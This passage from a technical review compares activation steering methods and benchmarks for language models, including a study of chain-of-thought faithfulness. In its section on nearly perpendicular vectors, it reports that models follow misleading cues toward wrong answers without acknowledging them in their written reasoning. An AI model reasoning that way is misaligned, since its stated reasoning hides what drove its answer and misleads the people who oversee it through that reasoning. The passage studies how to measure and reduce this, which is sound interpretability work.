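The difference of means improved the score by 11.8 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for the probe and 0.7 for a random direction. It also changed the model's output on ordinary text more than four times as much as the probe did, measured by KL divergence. For small interventions, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the strength, so halving the strength of the difference of means would lower its divergence to about 0.07, close to the probe's. If the gain also halved, it would be about 6 points, only slightly more than the probe's 4.3. The difference of means is the better choice for a researcher who wants the largest gain, but its advantage over the probe at equal divergence may be small.

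The average damage on ordinary text can miss narrower side effects. In a benchmark for image models, Zaigrajew and colleagues remove a concept's direction and check whether the model gets worse on images without the concept, which they call collateral damage. A linear support vector machine, a classifier similar to a logistic probe, separated the concepts best and gave the most nearly perpendicular directions for different concepts. Removing its directions still caused collateral damage, often more than removing directions from sparse autoencoders. A direction's classification score was therefore a poor guide to its side effects. The same check works for language models, using questions unrelated to the concept.

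### Nearly perpendicular vectors with similar effects

Directions that barely overlap can change behaviour by similar amounts. The clearest claim of this kind comes from *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, published in July 2026. It gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours it. Models often follow such cues without mentioning them in their written reasoning, and the paper aimed to make them mention the cues more often.

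The study built four vectors for each setting. Two are differences of means, one computed from the model's own responses with and without a mention of the cue, and the other from responses written to a template. The study trained the remaining two by gradient descent to make the model likely to write a chosen text. For one vector that text acknowledges the particular cue, and for the other it only states an intention to consider the hints in the problem.

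The cosine between the two difference-of-means vectors ranged from 0.80 in Gemma-3 12B to about 0 in Qwen-3.5 9B, and the optimised vectors were nearly perpendicular to both in all three models. Yet each of the four vectors made Gemma-3 12B mention the cue 24 to 28 percentage points more often on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

The study concludes that similar behaviour doesn't imply a shared direction. This is probably right, but the evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because the cosines and the large effects come from different settings. The cosines are for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Vectors that barely change the output are bound to have similar effects, and on GPQA the difference of means from the model's own responses raised mentions by only 2 points in Gemma-3 4B, 5 in Qwen and 6 in Gemma-3 12B. The 90% interval around the last figure is plus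 or minus 9 points.

The MMLU effects have a different weakness. The difference of means gave almost the same gain, 28 points, at strengths of 2.5 and 7.5. The effect had probably levelled off before the weakest strength tested, and vectors that differ at lower strengths can look equally good once they all reach a ceiling.

The MMLU effect doesn't look like random disturbance. At strength 5, the difference-of-means direction made the model start mentioning the cue in 29% of its responses and stop mentioning it in 3%. Random disturbance should have made the model stop mentioning the cue in more than 3% of responses. Accuracy on these questions fell by up to 7 points. Across settings, the share of looping or incoherent responses rose by 2 to 3 points on average.

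Two perpendicular vectors can have the same effect if the later layers respond to both in the same way, as the section on weighted cosines showed. Equal effects are easier to get when the researcher measures only one quantity, because the effect of a small intervention on that quantity depends only on the intervention's component along g, the quantity's gradient with respect to the activation. In thousands of dimensions, n perpendicular vectors of equal length can each have a cosine of 1/√n with g, and so change the quantity by the same amount.

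The vectors may also act through different later computations. One might make the model pay more attention to the cue, while another might make it begin its reasoning with a promise to consider any hints, and that text would then lead it to mention the cue. Both vectors would get the same score on a yes/no measure such as "mentions the cue".

Recording the activations in later layers would help to tell these explanations apart. For each vector, the researcher runs the same text with and without the intervention and subtracts to find the change in activations at each layer. They then take the cosine between the changes that different vectors cause at the same layer. If the cosine rises towards 1 in later layers, the vectors are different but have a shared effect on those layers. If it stays near zero while the behaviour matches, the vectors are more likely to produce that behaviour through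 different computations.

The study also found no relation between how well a probe detected acknowledgement and how well steering worked. In Gemma-3 12B on GPQA, the cue with the highest probe AUROC had the smallest steering effect. But the four AUROCs were all between 0.61 and 0.66, so this was a weak test.

### Steering benchmarks

Benchmarks compare more methods on more concepts. The standard one for language models is AxBench, which Wu and colleagues ran on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each of the four layers has 500 concepts, with 144 training texts per concept. AxBench tests detection and steering. For steering, a language model rates each response from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently.

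The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. For example, ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 3/(1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a vector that makes the model repeat "baseball" in broken sentences scores 0.

Difference of means was among the best methods for detection. Prompting worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, was the only direction-based method competitive with those two. It trains a single direction jointly for detection and steering. SAE latents trailed on both tasks.

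Several choices in the benchmark affect this ranking. For example, it runs PCA only on texts that contain the concept, so PCA can find the concept only if the concept's strength varies among the tokens of those texts. A poor result for this version is weak evidence about how well PCA works on contrast pairs.

The training texts also favour labelled methods. GPT-4o mini wrote the responses that contain the concept, while the model under study wrote the ones that don't, so a direction fitted to these labels can pick up differences between the two models' writing styles. The test set partly corrects for this with harder negative examples written by GPT-4o mini, but some of the labelled methods' lead in detection may still come from style.

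Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the benchmark treats SAEs unfairly by using one steering strength for all latents, because latents need different strengths. They instead choose among 20 strengths for each latent. Wu and colleagues seem, from their description, to have also chosen a strength for each concept, but they used only five of ten instructions, which makes the choice noisy. Jørgensen and Hansen's improvement may therefore come more from their better labels for the latents than from the strengths.

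Their result also has a selection effect, because they discarded latents that scored low on a measure meant to predict steering ability, then kept only the 50 best matches between latents and labels. They took most of their comparison figures from AxBench, which uses different concepts. Ranking the latents against difference of means would require running both on the same concepts.

All these steering scores also depend on a language model as judge, which Zaigrajew and colleagues call an imperfect substitute for human assessment. They avoid the problem by using image models, where they can test whether a classifier gives the right label.

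Newer benchmarks cover similar methods but don't always define them the same way. *RealControlBench* (2026) compares prompting with difference of means, PCA, a linear probe, an SAE decoder vector and the attention-head method of Li and colleagues. Its PCA uses texts with and without the concept, unlike AxBench's. It also includes linear artificial tomography (LAT), the method from *Representation Engineering*, as PCA on the differences within pairs, whereas AxBench forms the pairs at random. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), a suite for measuring the side effects of steering, follows AxBench and lists PCA as a method that needs no contrasting texts. PCA's rank in one of these benchmarks therefore can't be assumed to hold in another. Researchers would have to test the same vectors in both before they could attribute a difference to the models or the tasks.
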